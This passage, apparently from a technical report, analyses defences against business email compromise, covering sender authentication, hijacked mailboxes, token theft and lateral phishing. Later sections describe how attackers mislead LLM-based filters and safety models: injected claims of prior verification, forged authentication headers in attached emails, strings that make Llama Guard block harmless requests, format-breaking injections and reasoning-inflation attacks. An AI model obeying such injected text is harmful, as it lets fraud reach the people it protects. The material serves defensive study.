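The filter can therefore pass both emails, block both, or send both for checking, and the best choice depends on the costs. Suppose 1 in 200 such requests is fraudulent and each successful fraud costs $40,000. Passing every request then costs an average of $200 per message. If blocking a genuine request causes $50 of delay and confusion, blocking every request costs about $50 per message. Checking a request by calling a phone number already on file might cost $10. At that price, checking is cheaper than passing whenever more than 1 in 4,000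 requests is fraudulent.

The filter can still use the text to find messages that need a check, because requests to change bank details are rare enough for a company to confirm them all. Messages that only open a conversation are harder to check, since nobody would telephone every colleague who sends one. In Microsoft's review of email threats from April to June 2026, these openers made up 87% to 92% of first messages in business email compromise, while explicit requests for a payment or a document made up 3% to 8%.

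### Identity claims in the text

A statement in an email is evidence of who sent it only if the real sender could write it more easily than an impostor could. A name doesn't meet this test, and neither does a signature block, because anyone who has received one email from the supplier can copy the logo, job title and address. An impostor can also change the telephone number in the block, so the company should call the number it has on file.

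An attacker can invent both sides of a quoted thread, since it is just text in the message. A correct invoice number is slightly better evidence of the sender's identity, since a stranger might not know it. But it shows only that the writer has seen the invoice, and a filter without access to the company's accounts can't tell whether the number is correct.

A sender can write in an email that security systems have verified it, as in one of Hasan and colleagues' injected lines. That claim is not evidence of who sent the email, whatever effect it has on the model.

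Even in the From line, the sender chooses most of the text. The line contains a display name, such as the supplier's, and an address. According to *Comprehensive List of User Deception Techniques in Emails* (2026), a sender can in principle put anything in this field, although the receiving side may reject a forged address. Anyone who controls a domain can also choose what comes before the @ sign, including a chief executive's name.

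### What SPF, DKIM and DMARC check

SPF (Sender Policy Framework) checks whether a server is allowed to send mail for a domain. The domain's owner lists the permitted servers in the DNS, the internet's directory of domain names. The receiving server takes the domain from the envelope's sender address, which recipients normally don't see, and looks up whether the connecting server is on that domain's list.

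With DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the sending system signs the message with a private key and names the signing domain in a header. The receiving server gets the matching public key from the DNS and uses it to check the signature. If the signature is valid, someone with access to the domain's private key signed the message, and nobody has changed the signed parts since.

Neither check requires the From line to be true. An impostor could register a domain, set up SPF and DKIM for it, and pass both checks while putting the supplier's address in the From line. DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance) prevents this by comparing the domains. Let $d_F$ be the domain in the From line, $d_S$ the domain that passed SPF and $d_K$ a domain that passed DKIM. If the owner of $d_F$ has published a DMARC record, the message passes when

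$$d_S \sim d_F \quad \text{or} \quad d_K \sim d_F$$

The symbol $\sim$ stands for alignment, which the domain's owner can set to strict or relaxed. Strict alignment requires the two domains to be identical. Relaxed alignment, which nearly all owners use, only requires them to belong to the same organisation's domain, so mail signed by one of a supplier's subdomains can pass as mail from another.

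The owner can also use the DMARC record to ask receivers to treat failing mail as suspicious, to declare that a failure clearly indicates misuse of the domain, or to express no preference. If the owner has published no record, DMARC produces no verdict.

Herr and Levine (2026) set out the current rules in *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*, which the IETF, an internet standards body, published in May 2026 as a Proposed Standard. Misle (2026), who writes for the email security vendor Red Sift, explains in *DMARCbis is now an IETF Proposed Standard* that the 2015 version it replaces had only informational status. Misle also mentions that large providers such as Google, Yahoo and Microsoft have set their own requirements for bulk senders. An attacker with a domain can set up authentication for it as easily as an honest sender can.

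A genuine message can fail DMARC. An automatically forwarded email arrives from a server that isn't on the original domain's SPF list, although its DKIM signature usually survives. Under the new standard, receivers therefore must not reject a message only because its domain's owner has asked for rejection. A receiver with no other information must treat the message as suspicious instead. Herr and Levine acknowledge that few receivers make such allowances for forwarded mail and doubt that the standard will change this. Mailing lists have adapted by changing the From line so that their messages pass, which means the line may no longer show the author's address.

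A DMARC pass proves only that the domain's owner authorised the use of the domain in that message. It doesn't verify the part of the address before the @ sign or the owner's honesty. The check can still distinguish the two identical bank requests if the impostor forges the supplier's exact address and the supplier has set up DMARC, because the real email passes and the forged one fails.

Mistakes by a domain's owner can weaken this protection. Some owners publish SPF lists so broad that they include servers strangers can use. Under relaxed alignment, an attacker who takes control of the DNS records for one forgotten subdomain can send mail that passes as the parent organisation. Messages with more than one From address fall outside the standard, and a receiver has to handle them separately so that attackers can't use them to evade the check.

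### Which headers the filter can rely on

Passing the email's headers to the model doesn't verify the sender, because the sender writes many of them. Shang et al. (2026), in *PhishSigma++*, assume that an attacker controls the subject, the display name and the Reply-To line, which determines where replies go, but not the results of SPF, DKIM and DMARC. The assumption about those results is reasonable when the attacker imitates somebody else's domain, but attackers can make email from their own domain pass all three checks.

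Shang et al. also assume that attackers can't alter the Received lines that mail servers add as a message travels, but *PiMRef* warns that attackers can easily manipulate these lines. Each claim is true of some lines, because an attacker can write false ones before sending the message but can't change those that the receiving organisation's servers add later. A filter can rely on the later lines if its code can identify the organisation's servers.

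The Authentication-Results header needs similar care. Kucherawy recommends that programs ignore it by default until an administrator has confirmed that the border server removes forged copies. Removing them from the top of the message is not enough if the filter also reads attached emails, because mail servers generally don't change an attached email's own headers. If the filter's code puts the whole attachment into the prompt, the model may mistake a forged "pass" inside it for the receiving server's own result. In June 2026, Microsoft observed an attack campaign whose messages each contained an attached email disguised as a meeting recording.

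A genuine authentication result can also mislead the model. If the prompt includes only the fact that the email passed, the model may take this as evidence that the email is safe, although spammers can sign their emails too. It would be better to tell the model which domain passed and explain that the pass confirms nothing else. Ordinary code can also act on a failure without using the model.

### Impostors who pass every check

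DMARC deals only with forgery of an exact domain. It does not cover lookalike domains, false display names, or the content of the message.

On 1 June 2026 an attacker used this gap to send fraudulent requests to more than 67,000 people at over 42,000 organisations in less than three hours. According to Microsoft, the emails came from a Slovak domain through Amazon's bulk email service. They passed SPF, and their DKIM signature aligned with the From line. The display names were those of executives at the impersonated companies. In one version the attacker asked for a list of unpaid invoices with customers' contact details, and in another asked the payroll department to send a salary to a new account.

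Neither version had a malicious link or attachment. The attacker wanted a reply, which would go to mailboxes on domains resembling those of real email providers. The list of unpaid invoices would also help with later fraud, because it shows which customers expect to make a payment and might believe a message about new bank details.

A second campaign two weeks later targeted more than 107,000 people. Its display names and subject lines began with the name of the recipient's organisation, as if the message were internal. The emails came from an unrelated domain and passed DKIM for that domain. They were sent through Barracuda's outbound mail service, but a sending service's good reputation is weak evidence about the customer using it.

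Attackers can also misuse a platform's reputation in links. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* used phishing emails that emphasised links to trusted hosting platforms, where the platform owns the domain but an attacker can control the page. The emails did not forge senders at well-known domains that enforce authentication policies, since a careful attacker would avoid doing so.

*PiMRef* estimates that only 10% of the phishing emails in PhishPot, a public collection, forge the sender's address. The other 90% come from accounts or domains that the attacker controls, so a filter that treats every authenticated message as safe would miss most of the phishing in that collection. DMARC may still be useful, because attackers might forge far more addresses if nobody checked them.

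### Detection with and without sender information

Experiments with language models suggest that sender information helps, but they don't measure the value of verification. When Toth and colleagues added the sender's address, links and attachment names, the number of phishing emails that Qwen-2.5-72B labelled valid fell from 1,190 to 882. However, the share of spam it recognised also fell from 25% to 19%, and Gemini-3.1-Pro's share fell from 29% to 25%. Most of the missed spam was labelled valid. This may be partly because the rules for creating the dataset allowed both spam and legitimate mail to use real company domains.

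The models in that test received no SPF, DKIM or DMARC results, so they could judge only whether an address looked plausible. The supplier's real address would have looked plausible on a forged email, but the dataset's rules excluded such emails from its generated phishing on the assumption that SPF would catch them.

*ChatSpamDetector* (Koide, Fukushi and colleagues, 2024) gave GPT-4 an email's headers along with its body, but removed the DKIM and DMARC signature fields to shorten the prompt. The system classified 99.7% of about 2,000 emails correctly. The phishing came from one collection and the legitimate mail from another, so the model could have benefited from differences between the collections unrelated to phishing.

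The same system did much worse in later tests. *PiMRef* reports running it with GPT-4 and finding that it flagged 9.9% of legitimate emails from the source Koide and colleagues had used. It caught every phishing email from PhishPot, the collection Koide and colleagues had tested it on, but only 37% of those from another collection. *PiMRef* attributes the poor results to a lack of outside facts. For example, GPT-4 might accept an invitation to a conference on human-robot interaction from an address at humanrobot.com because the domain fits the subject. The conference actually uses a different domain, but nothing in the email reveals this.

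A detector can also learn misleading patterns from headers. D-Fence, a conventional detector in the same comparison, relied heavily on the number of Received lines, apparently because legitimate mail in its training data had passed through more servers. It flagged 97% of legitimate mail from a new source.

*MultiPhishGuard* (2025) used separate GPT-4o agents for text, links and metadata, and detected phishing less well without the metadata agent. The full system flagged 2.7% of legitimate emails, compared with 20.5% for a single GPT-4o agent. Sender information can't account for the whole difference, since the full system also learned how much weight to give each agent and trained on difficult examples. All the legitimate mail dated from 2008 or earlier, while 402 of the 979 phishing emails were from 2024, so dates and header formats alone could also have identified many of the phishing emails.

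None of these experiments compared a model's verdicts on the same emails with and without a trustworthy DMARC result. An operator could make this comparison on the organisation's own mail by running each message three times: with the text alone, with the sender's address added, and with both the address and the receiving server's DMARC result. The test set would need forged copies of real addresses as well as lookalikes, because a model can't detect an exact copy from the address alone.

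### Checking claimed identities against known domains

A filter can go further by checking whether the address belongs to whoever the message claims to be from. In *PiMRef*, a small language model first finds the phrases in which the sender claims an identity, such as the name of a bank or conference. The system then looks up that identity in a directory of official email domains. Finally, it checks for a request to act, such as a link to click or a question to answer. It raises an alarm if the message contains a request and the sender's domain doesn't belong to any identity the message claims.

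If the sender claims to be a colleague, the system instead compares the sender's domain with the recipient's. It caught 91% of the messages in one phishing collection with this comparison and 65% without it. The system also flags a message only if it asks the recipient to act. Without this condition, false alarms rose from 1.2% to 13.8% of legitimate mail.

The table compares the system with Koide and colleagues' detector and with SpamAssassin.

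| Test emails | *PiMRef* | GPT-4 detector | SpamAssassin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate mail flagged (2,103 emails) | 1.2% | 9.9% | 0.8% |
| Phishing from 2015 to 2023 caught (2,053) | 91.2% | 36.6% | 2.5% |
| PhishPot phishing caught (794) | 93.1% | 100% | 8.1% |
| Personalised machine-written phishing caught (14,672) | 86.4% | 76.0% | 0.2% |

The paper's abstract gives a false positive rate of 0.81%, but in the detailed results that figure belongs to SpamAssassin.

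Rewording has less effect on this kind of check, because the impostor still has to claim an identity. When GPT-4o rearranged 500 of the personalised phishing emails and moved their links, *PiMRef* still caught 81% of them, compared with 48% for the GPT-4 detector.

On a larger set of 90,155 legitimate emails, the system raised 250 false alarms, a rate of 0.28%. Many organisations send real mail from domains that don't match their names. The *Wall Street Journal*, for example, sends newsletters from the domain of its parent company, Dow Jones. Exempting the ten most frequent senders would have removed 216 of the 250 alarms. Each exemption would have to cover one exact address and one claimed identity, and apply only if the message passes sender verification, because an attacker could otherwise forge the exempt address.

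Three volunteers also used the system on their own mail. The published precision of 90.3% implies 93 correct alarms and 10 false ones. But the researchers had sent 87 of those 93 phishing emails as simulations. With only the six real ones, precision would have been 6 out of 16, or about 38%.

DMARC and a directory of domains cover different kinds of impersonation. The table is for the case where the real supplier is in the directory and has set up DMARC.

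| Impostor's method | DMARC | Directory of known domains |
|---|---|---|
| Forges the supplier's exact domain | Fails | No mismatch |
| Uses a lookalike domain | Can pass | Mismatch |
| Puts the supplier's name on an unrelated domain | Can pass | Mismatch |
| Claims to be a company that isn't in the directory | Can pass | No entry to compare |
| Claims no clear identity | Can pass | Nothing to compare |

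The first row shows why a directory can't replace authentication. *A Gmail-Based Phishing Detection Prototype for Nigerian Fintech Emails Using Sender Checks* (2026) describes a tool that compares the address shown in Gmail with a list of known financial companies, which the paper distinguishes from DMARC. A perfectly forged address would match the list. The evaluation measured only the text classifier, so it provides no error rates for the sender check.

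A general directory will also omit many suppliers. *PiMRef* started with 5,600 organisations that phishers had impersonated and found official email domains for 3,650 of them. Its program can search for a new organisation's domains, but this takes about seven minutes per name and missed some official domains in a sample of 100 organisations. A company can build a better list for its own suppliers by copying their domains from its contracts and payment records, provided that nobody updates the list based on an email.

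Attackers can also make the claimed identity harder to match. Deleting a character from a company's name reduced correct matches from 100% to 73% in the researchers' test, and a vague or abbreviated name might avoid the check altogether. Because one matching identity is enough to prevent an alarm, an attacker who sends from a well-known platform's domain might also get past the filter by claiming to write for both the supplier and the platform. The researchers didn't test this attack.

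For the two identical bank requests, a company could require a DMARC pass and a sender domain that matches its supplier records. The DMARC check stops an impostor who forges the supplier's domain, and the records check stops one who uses a lookalike domain. An impostor who has taken over the supplier's real mailbox passes both checks, so the company should still confirm the new bank details by telephone.

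## When the message comes from a compromised account

An attacker with a compromised account sends from the genuine mailbox, so sender verification has no forgery to detect. A spoofed message only displays the real address and can fail verification. Help Net Security's *The ARToken phishing panel targets Microsoft 365 accounts* (2026) describes two spoofed emails that a life-sciences company received on 20 April 2026. They were sent in the name of a billing contact at a real Wisconsin contractor, asked about unpaid invoices, and failed SPF, DKIM and DMARC. If the attacker had sent the same text from the contractor's own mailbox, it would have passed every check the contractor had set up.

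The link in those emails belonged to an operation that takes over Microsoft 365 accounts. A spoofed email that fools one recipient can therefore give the attacker a genuine account for the next fraud.

### What the attacker gains with the mailbox

The mailbox contains the owner's past correspondence, including real invoice numbers, amounts and due dates. Attackers used to need time to read it all, but EvilTokens, a criminal service launched in February 2026, gave them an AI chatbot to do the reading. The chatbot could summarise and translate emails, find invoices and discussions of bank transfers, suggest whom to impersonate, and draft messages in the name of a trusted contact. Help Net Security's *Microsoft disrupts EvilTokens phishing service that gave criminals access to 12,000 inboxes* (2026) puts the price of the service at $1,500 plus a recurring $500 subscription.

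The attacker can also reply in an ongoing email thread. The AgentPhishing emails only looked like they continued an earlier task, and several agents still missed them.

Recipients trust messages from a compromised account, and the attacker can reply to anyone who questions one. In a January 2026 case at energy companies, the attacker sent more than 600 phishing emails to one victim's contacts. When recipients asked whether the email was genuine, the attacker replied, possibly to confirm that it was, and then deleted the exchange, according to ITPro's *Microsoft warns of rising AitM phishing attacks on energy sector*. A warning that told recipients to check by replying to the sender would have directed their questions to the attacker.

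Messages between two employees may never reach a filter on the border server, which receives mail from outside and handles internal mail only if the organisation routes it there. An attacker who controls an employee's account may also be able to report phishing as safe, which could mislead a filter that learns from user reports.

### How attackers get past multi-factor authentication

Multi-factor authentication requires something besides a password, such as an approval on the user's phone. After the user signs in, the service issues a session token, a piece of data that keeps the browser signed in. Anyone with a copy of the token can use the account without passing the multi-factor check.

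In an adversary-in-the-middle attack, the victim follows a phishing link to a server that relays the genuine sign-in page. The victim enters the password and approves the real prompt, and the server keeps the returned token. In device-code phishing, the attacker starts a sign-in on another device and persuades the victim to enter its code on Microsoft's real page, which authorises the attacker's device.

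The security company Huntress tracked one campaign from 14 July to 22 September 2026. The attacker used stolen tokens to sign in 497 times to accounts at 79 organisations. In one incident, the attacker was using the session four minutes after the victim reached the authentication prompt. Help Net Security's *Microsoft 365 accounts compromised at 79 organizations, no passwords needed* (2026) also describes how the attacker hid a fraud. The attacker emailed an outside accountant about payroll from a hijacked mailbox and set a rule to catch incoming messages that mentioned payroll or bank details. Five minutes later, the attacker added a second rule that hid all mail from the accountant.

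A new password doesn't necessarily end such an attack. At 19 of the organisations, the attacker had replaced the victim's authentication methods within three hours. Huntress also found at least 48 computers that the attacker had registered in victims' directories. Besides changing the password, the organisation has to cancel open sessions and remove the devices, authentication methods and inbox rules that the attacker added.

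The emails that start these attacks can be ordinary phishing. Between 14 and 16 April 2026, Microsoft observed a campaign that targeted more than 35,000 users at over 13,000 organisations with emails about supposed code of conduct breaches. The emails passed authentication for domains that the attacker probably controlled. Each began with a notice claiming that the links and attachments had been reviewed and approved. This kind of false context can also mislead a language model. Microsoft doesn't say how many accounts the attacker took over.

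Multi-factor authentication is still worth having. In Microsoft's data from early 2025, as summarised by the security vendor SOCRadar, password guessing made up more than 97% of attacks on identities, while token theft and similar methods made up less than 3%. These figures count attempts, so they probably understate token theft's share of successful break-ins. Rules about where and how users may sign in also help. During the campaign Huntress tracked, four organisations with such rules blocked one of the attacker's addresses 1,052 times.

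### What business email compromise costs

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) gives the losses that victims reported to its Internet Crime Complaint Center.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints of business email compromise | 21,442 | 24,768 |
| Reported losses | $2.77 billion | $3.05 billion |
| Average loss per complaint | about $129,000 | about $123,000 |

Only investment fraud cost victims more than business email compromise in 2025. Phishing and spoofing drew almost eight times as many complaints, but their average loss was only about $1,100.

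Microsoft counts the attacks it detects, most of which presumably earn the attacker nothing. It counted about 10.7 million in the first quarter of 2026, then nearly 9 million in April, 3.4 million in May and 3.9 million in June. It attributes the April peak to a few very large campaigns. For the year to June 2026, InfoCom's *Η AI επιταχύνει τις κυβερνοεπιθέσεις και αυξάνει την πίεση στις επιχειρήσεις* (2026), also using Microsoft's data, reports more than 46 million attacks in which someone impersonated a business contact.

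Neither organisation's totals separate compromised accounts from other impersonation. Microsoft's totals include the June campaign that put executives' names on emails from an unrelated Slovak domain. The figures therefore measure the scale of the fraud, but not how much of it a filter could stop by verifying senders.

### Phishing from hijacked employee accounts

In lateral phishing, an attacker uses one employee's account to phish other people, inside or outside the organisation. *Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale* (Ho, Cidon and colleagues, 2019) covers 113 million emails that employees at 92 organisations sent between April and October 2018. All 92 were customers of the security company Barracuda, where several of the researchers worked. The researchers obtained the emails through the organisations' Office 365 mailboxes, so they could include internal messages.

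"Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale" (Ho et al., 2019) reports 1,902 distinct phishing emails sent from 154 hijacked accounts at 33 organisations. Of the 101,276 recipients, 41% worked at the same organisation as the account's owner, and a filter that checked only external mail would have missed the messages sent to them. Among the organisations chosen at random, 14% had at least one such attack within seven months.

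The detector is a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. Its inputs are how many recipients an email has, how unusual that group of recipients is, how rare the linked domains are, and whether the text contains any of about 150 phrases common in phishing. The table shows the weight of each input in the trained classifier.

| Feature | Share of importance |
|---|---|
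| Rarity of the linked domain on the internet | 0.42 |
| Number of recipients | 0.34 |
| How unusual the group of recipients is | 0.17 |
| Suspicious phrases in the text | 0.06 |
| Rarity of the linked domain within the organisation | 0.01 |

Ho and colleagues trained the detector on emails from the first three months and tested it on emails from the next four, including some from 40 organisations that were not in the training data. They counted emails with the same sender and subject as one incident. The detector caught 96 of 110 known incidents (87.3%), including 49 that nobody had reported. It also raised 316 false alarms on 87.4 million emails, fewer than four per million. Only 23% of its alerts were correct, but the false alarms averaged less than one per organisation per month, which a security team could probably handle.

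The detection rate may be overstated because the researchers could count only attacks that a user reported or one of their own methods found. This count might miss an inconspicuous message to one carefully chosen person. The detector also requires a suspicious link, so it can't catch a payment request without one.

Ho and colleagues tried two detectors that relied more on the text. In the test period, one compared each new email with known phishing, and it found 8 incidents and missed 57 that users had reported. The other looked for imitations of popular business emails and found no lateral phishing. Many of the phishing emails contained only a few words, such as an announcement of a new contract, followed by a link and the account owner's real signature. A language model would handle changes of wording better than these detectors did, but it would still have to distinguish such a message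 from a colleague's genuine note about a contract.

Most attackers in 2018 made little use of what was in the mailbox. Only 7% of incidents had content specific to the recipient or organisation, and 3 of 180 addressed the recipient by name. Services like EvilTokens remove much of the work of tailoring messages, so current attacks may be more specific. If attackers also write to fewer people, a detector that depends on the number of recipients will catch fewer attacks.

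### Writing style as a check on the sender

A filter could compare the style of a message, including its greetings, punctuation and sentence length, with that of the account owner's earlier mail. This assumes that an impostor writes differently from the owner and that the filter can measure the difference.

Ho and colleagues describe an earlier system, IdentityMailer, that built a model of each employee from writing style, sending times and other message data. It wrongly flagged between 1% and 10% of legitimate emails. Even the lower rate would have produced about 874,000 false alarms on the 87.4 million emails in Ho and colleagues' test period, which contained 110 known incidents.

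Language models weaken the assumption further. Clumsy second-language writing used to expose some fraudsters, but *AI is giving attackers a head start, Microsoft warns* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports Microsoft's view that AI has removed this clue. That is a vendor's judgement about identity fraud in general, and it doesn't establish how well a model can imitate a particular person. But an attacker with access to the mailbox can give the model many examples of the owner's writing. Because the filter would learn the owner's style from the same sent mail, the attacker could write several drafts and send the one closest to that mail, without testing any of them on the filter.

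The attacker may not need a language model to pass as the owner. A six-word reply is too short to identify its writer, and for a longer one the attacker can copy sentences from the owner's earlier messages. The owner's style may also change when they write on a phone or start using a language model for routine mail, so genuine messages may look unusual.

A mismatch with the owner's usual style can still expose a careless attacker, and the filter can count it as weak evidence against the message, but it should not count a match in the message's favour. To test a style detector against this threat, a designer would have to give the simulated attacker the owner's sent mail and a current language model, and report both the detection rate and the false alarms on the owner's genuine mail.

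### Signals that the attacker may still leave

A verified address does not mean the sender is trustworthy when the account is compromised, because the whole address is correct, even the part before the @ sign.

Leniency towards regular correspondents helps an attacker who has compromised an account. Suppose a filter flags messages from strangers at a phishing probability of 0.5, but messages from regular contacts only at 0.9. A message that scores 0.8 would be flagged if it came from a stranger, but it gets through if it comes from a regular contact's hijacked account. A designer can limit the damage by never applying the higher threshold to requests for money, passwords or changes to payment details.

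A link to a domain the sender has never used before is still useful evidence of phishing, because taking over a mailbox doesn't give the attacker a reputable website. But the attacker can put the phishing page on a file-sharing service. *Microsoft Flags Multi-Stage AitM Phishing and BEC Attacks Targeting Energy Firms* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes emails that imitated shared SharePoint documents and probably came from an organisation the attacker had already compromised. Ho and colleagues treated every link to such a service as a link to an unknown domain, because they couldn't judge the page without opening it.

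A sudden message to hundreds of people is a strong signal that an account has been compromised. More than 94% of the attackers in the 2018 data wrote to over 100 people, though the share is probably lower for lateral phishing in general, because the detector looked for large groups of recipients. A fraud aimed at one accountant creates no unusual volume. Attackers can also choose familiar recipients. In 44 of the 154 hijacked accounts, the attacker wrote to at least a third of the people the owner had recently emailed.

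The time of sending was weak evidence of compromise. Of 165 incidents from accounts in regular use, 147 fell within the hours when the owner normally sent mail.

Microsoft's products can raise an alert when a session token is used in an unusual way or when the same user seems to sign in from two distant places. A language model can't infer this from the text of a message. The organisation that runs the account can connect a suspicious sign-in to the emails that follow it and hold them. A customer who receives mail from a supplier's hijacked account normally can't see the supplier's sign-in records and has to rely on the supplier to notice.

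### A payment change inside a genuine thread

Suppose a supplier and a customer have been emailing about an unpaid invoice. An attacker takes over the supplier's mailbox and replies in the same thread, asking the customer to pay into a different bank account. The reply has no link or attachment, and it goes only to the person who handles the invoice.

As with the two identical bank requests, the supplier could have written the same text $x$. This time $s$, everything the customer's filter knows about the sender, including authentication results and past correspondence, would also have been the same, so

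$$P(\text{flag} \mid \text{supplier}) = P(\text{flag} \mid \text{attacker}) = V(x, s)$$

When an attacker uses a supplier's account, sender information can't show which of them wrote the message. The table compares this attacker with an impostor who uses a lookalike domain.

| Check by the customer | Impostor with a lookalike domain | Attacker in the supplier's mailbox |
|---|---|---|
| DMARC | Can pass, for the wrong domain | Passes, for the right domain |
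| Supplier's domain on file | Mismatch | Match |
| Earlier messages in the customer's mailbox | Missing | Present |
| Writing style | May differ | Attacker can copy it |
| Links, recipients and volume | Nothing unusual | Nothing unusual |
| Supplier's sign-in records | Irrelevant | May be unusual, but the customer can't see them |
| Bank account on file | Mismatch | Mismatch |
| Telephone call to a number on file | Supplier denies the request | Supplier denies the request |

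The filter can still detect that the message asks for a change of bank details. It should look up the old bank account number in the customer's payment records or in its stored copies of earlier emails, rather than in the messages quoted below the reply, which the attacker can edit. A different number proves only that the details have changed, as they would in a genuine request. The filter's best response is therefore to hold the payment request for confirmation, whatever probability of phishing the model gives.

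Steven Masada of Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit advises organisations to verify payment changes through a trusted second channel, meaning a way to reach the supplier outside the email thread. This defence assumes that the attacker doesn't control that channel too. An email reply doesn't meet that condition, even in a new thread, because it goes to the same mailbox. In the 2018 data, 107 attackers received at least one reply from a recipient, and 27 of them wrote back to reassure people.

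Checking by chat message may also fail, because a stolen Microsoft 365 session may give the attacker access to the owner's Teams account. The attacker could then receive messages sent to that account or send messages from it. An incoming call is no better as proof, since the caller chooses when to call and whom to impersonate. Microsoft recorded nearly ten times as many malicious Teams calls per week at the end of June 2026 as in mid-2025.

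The customer should instead call a number that it recorded before the request arrived and has not since changed because of an email. The person who answers should confirm the new account number, not just that the supplier has changed banks, because the supplier may really have changed banks even though the account in the email is the attacker's. The call can still fail if the attacker has taken over the telephone number, for example by having it moved to another SIM card. The FBI received 971 complaints of such SIM swaps in 2025. Calling a landline or a second contact at the supplier would make this attack harder.

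At the average loss of $123,000 reported by the FBI, a $10 call is worthwhile if more than about 1 in 12,300 such requests is fraudulent. The average covers only frauds that victims reported, so a company that pays small invoices should use its own figures.

Banks can sometimes catch a fraudulent payment after it has been sent. In March 2025 the FBI had an account frozen after a home buyer in Missouri sent more than $1.3 million to it on instructions in a fraudulent email. The following month a city government office in Oregon sent over $6 million to the same account. The receiving bank recognised the account and asked the Oregon bank to confirm the payment instructions. They turned out to be fraudulent, and the Oregon bank recalled the transfer. Recovery is far from certain, however. In 2025 the FBI's recovery team asked banks to freeze money in 3,900 thefts of all kinds, and the banks froze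 58% of the amount at stake.

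## False alarms, missing verdicts and filters that can act

An attacker using a supplier's mailbox and a stranger forging an address both want a malicious message to be delivered. But an attacker might instead want the filter to block legitimate mail, return no verdict, or take some action other than filtering. Most tests measure only whether malicious messages get through.

| Attacker's goal | Harm | What a test should measure |
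|---|---|---|
| Malicious message labelled safe | Fraud or a stolen password | Attack success rate |
| Honest mail blocked | Lost or late messages | False positive rate on honest mail that contains the attacker's text |
| No verdict | Depends on whether the system delivers or holds the message | Share of messages without a usable verdict, and time per verdict |
| Filter put to another use | Leaked data, unauthorised mail or misleading text | Unauthorised actions and disclosures |

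### Making honest mail look malicious

Filters raise false alarms without any attacker, as they did on Hasan and colleagues' translated emails, but an attacker can also cause them. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, used a program to find short strings that make a safety model reject harmless requests. Strings of about 30 characters made Llama Guard 3 block more than 97% of those requests. The program needed the model's weights, which anyone can download.

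The attacker in that study could add the string to every request the victim sent, for example by altering a template on the victim's computer. An email attacker usually can't edit other people's messages and has to get an honest sender to copy the text. A company's automatic reply to a support form might copy it, as might an employee who forwards the attacker's email to a customer. The attack would then affect only the messages that carry the copied text, but the harm could spread if the system also lowers a sender's reputation after each flagged message.

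If a filter ignored quoted text, phishers would put their lures in fake quotations. It would be safer to judge the new and quoted parts separately, and to send a message to review if only the quoted part looks malicious.

### Messages that produce no verdict

A message can make the model refuse to answer. *Clouding the Mirror* tested text meant to trigger safety rules, such as a request for violent content. The model may decline, or a moderation service around it may reject the request before the model judges the message. An honest email could have the same effect, for instance if a lawyer forwards a client's threatening messages.

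An attacker can also inject instructions to answer in a different format, with other field names or in another language, so that the filter's code can't parse the answer. In several of the paper's cases, the model's written reasons still mentioned signs of phishing, but the structured answer was unusable. InjectDefuser repairs small formatting errors and treats large ones as possible manipulation. A stricter design lets the model produce only tokens that form a permitted label. That prevents malformed answers, but a model that would otherwise have refused has to return a label, and the operator can't tell that label from an ordinary verdict.

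Very long messages can exceed the model's input limit. If the code keeps only the beginning, an attacker can put the malicious request after the cutoff so that the model judges only the harmless part. The system should treat a truncated message as having no verdict.

Some text makes a model reason for much longer than it needs to. In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and Naseh (2025) added decoy problems to the material that reasoning models used to answer questions. The models produced 13, 46 and 12 times as many reasoning tokens on three test sets, while their answers stayed correct. A test that measured only accuracy would have missed the attack. The hidden text in the August 2025 Gmail phishing email that Apostol reported may have been an attempt at the same kind of attack.

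Models that only perform safety checks seem to resist unrelated puzzles meant to lengthen their reasoning. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried six earlier methods on such a model in *From Shield to Target*, and none lengthened its reasoning by more than 20%. Text designed for safety models made the reasoning 13 to 63 times longer. Where several AI agents shared one safety model, a single slow check made the other agents wait about two minutes. If an email filter works through a shared queue, one sender's messages could similarly delay everyone's mail.

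Limiting the filter's reasoning ends the delay but may leave the message without a verdict. A filter that answers without reasoning avoids this attack, but Gros and Gleave's results for GPT-5.4 mini suggest that it may be easier to mislead.

### Delivering or holding mail without a verdict

A system fails open if it delivers a message that has no verdict, and fails closed if it holds or rejects the message. Mail servers already have settings for this. The *MILTER README* for Postfix, a widely used mail server, lists four responses to a failed filter: ask the sending server to try again later (the default), accept the message, reject it, or quarantine it. Since version 3.0, Postfix has also allowed a separate time limit and error setting for each filter. Danami's *Milter Settings* gives "accept" as the default, while Dr.Web's *[Milter] Section* gives "reject", with a time limit of 40 seconds.

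Asking the sending server to retry works well during an outage, because legitimate mail arrives late but intact. It works less well when a message's text causes the filter to fail, since the filter will probably fail on every attempt. This keeps out a phishing email, but it also keeps out a legitimate email that causes the same failure.

Zhou and colleagues tested both policies on an AI agent that performed ten shopping tasks, with a 30-second limit on each safety check. When the system allowed actions whose checks timed out, the agent submitted a payment without review. When the system blocked those actions, it stopped 34 of 55 actions, and the agent completed three tasks, compared with five without an attack.

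Whether a filter fails open or closed also affects how to interpret published attack success rates. *Clouding the Mirror* counts a missing verdict as a success for the attacker. That is right for email if the filter fails open, but if it fails closed, a missing verdict keeps the phishing email out. A designer should therefore report false "safe" labels and missing verdicts separately.

Let $q$ be the share of phishing among messages without a verdict, $L$ the average loss from delivering a phishing email, and $H$ the cost of holding and reviewing a message. Delivering is cheaper when

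$$qL < H$$

Suppose $L$ is $500 and $H$ is $2. Delivering these messages is then cheaper if fewer than 1 in 250 are phishing. The table compares three days, each with 100 ordinary messages that get no verdict. On average, 1 in 1,000 such messages is phishing.

| Day | Messages without a verdict | Expected phishing among them | Cost of delivering all | Cost of holding all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 100 | 0.1 | $50 | $200 |
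| Attacker adds 50 phishing emails | 150 | 50.1 | $25,050 | $300 |
| Attacker adds 10,000 harmless emails | 10,100 | 0.1 | $50 | $20,200 |

Failing open is cheaper on an ordinary day, but an attacker who knows the policy can exploit it with a few phishing emails. An attacker who wants disruption can exploit failing closed by filling the review queue. The $2 estimate for holding a message is also optimistic. If each message took 30 minutes to review and the analyst earned $60 an hour, holding it would cost $30, and delivering would be cheaper as long as fewer than 6% of the messages were phishing.

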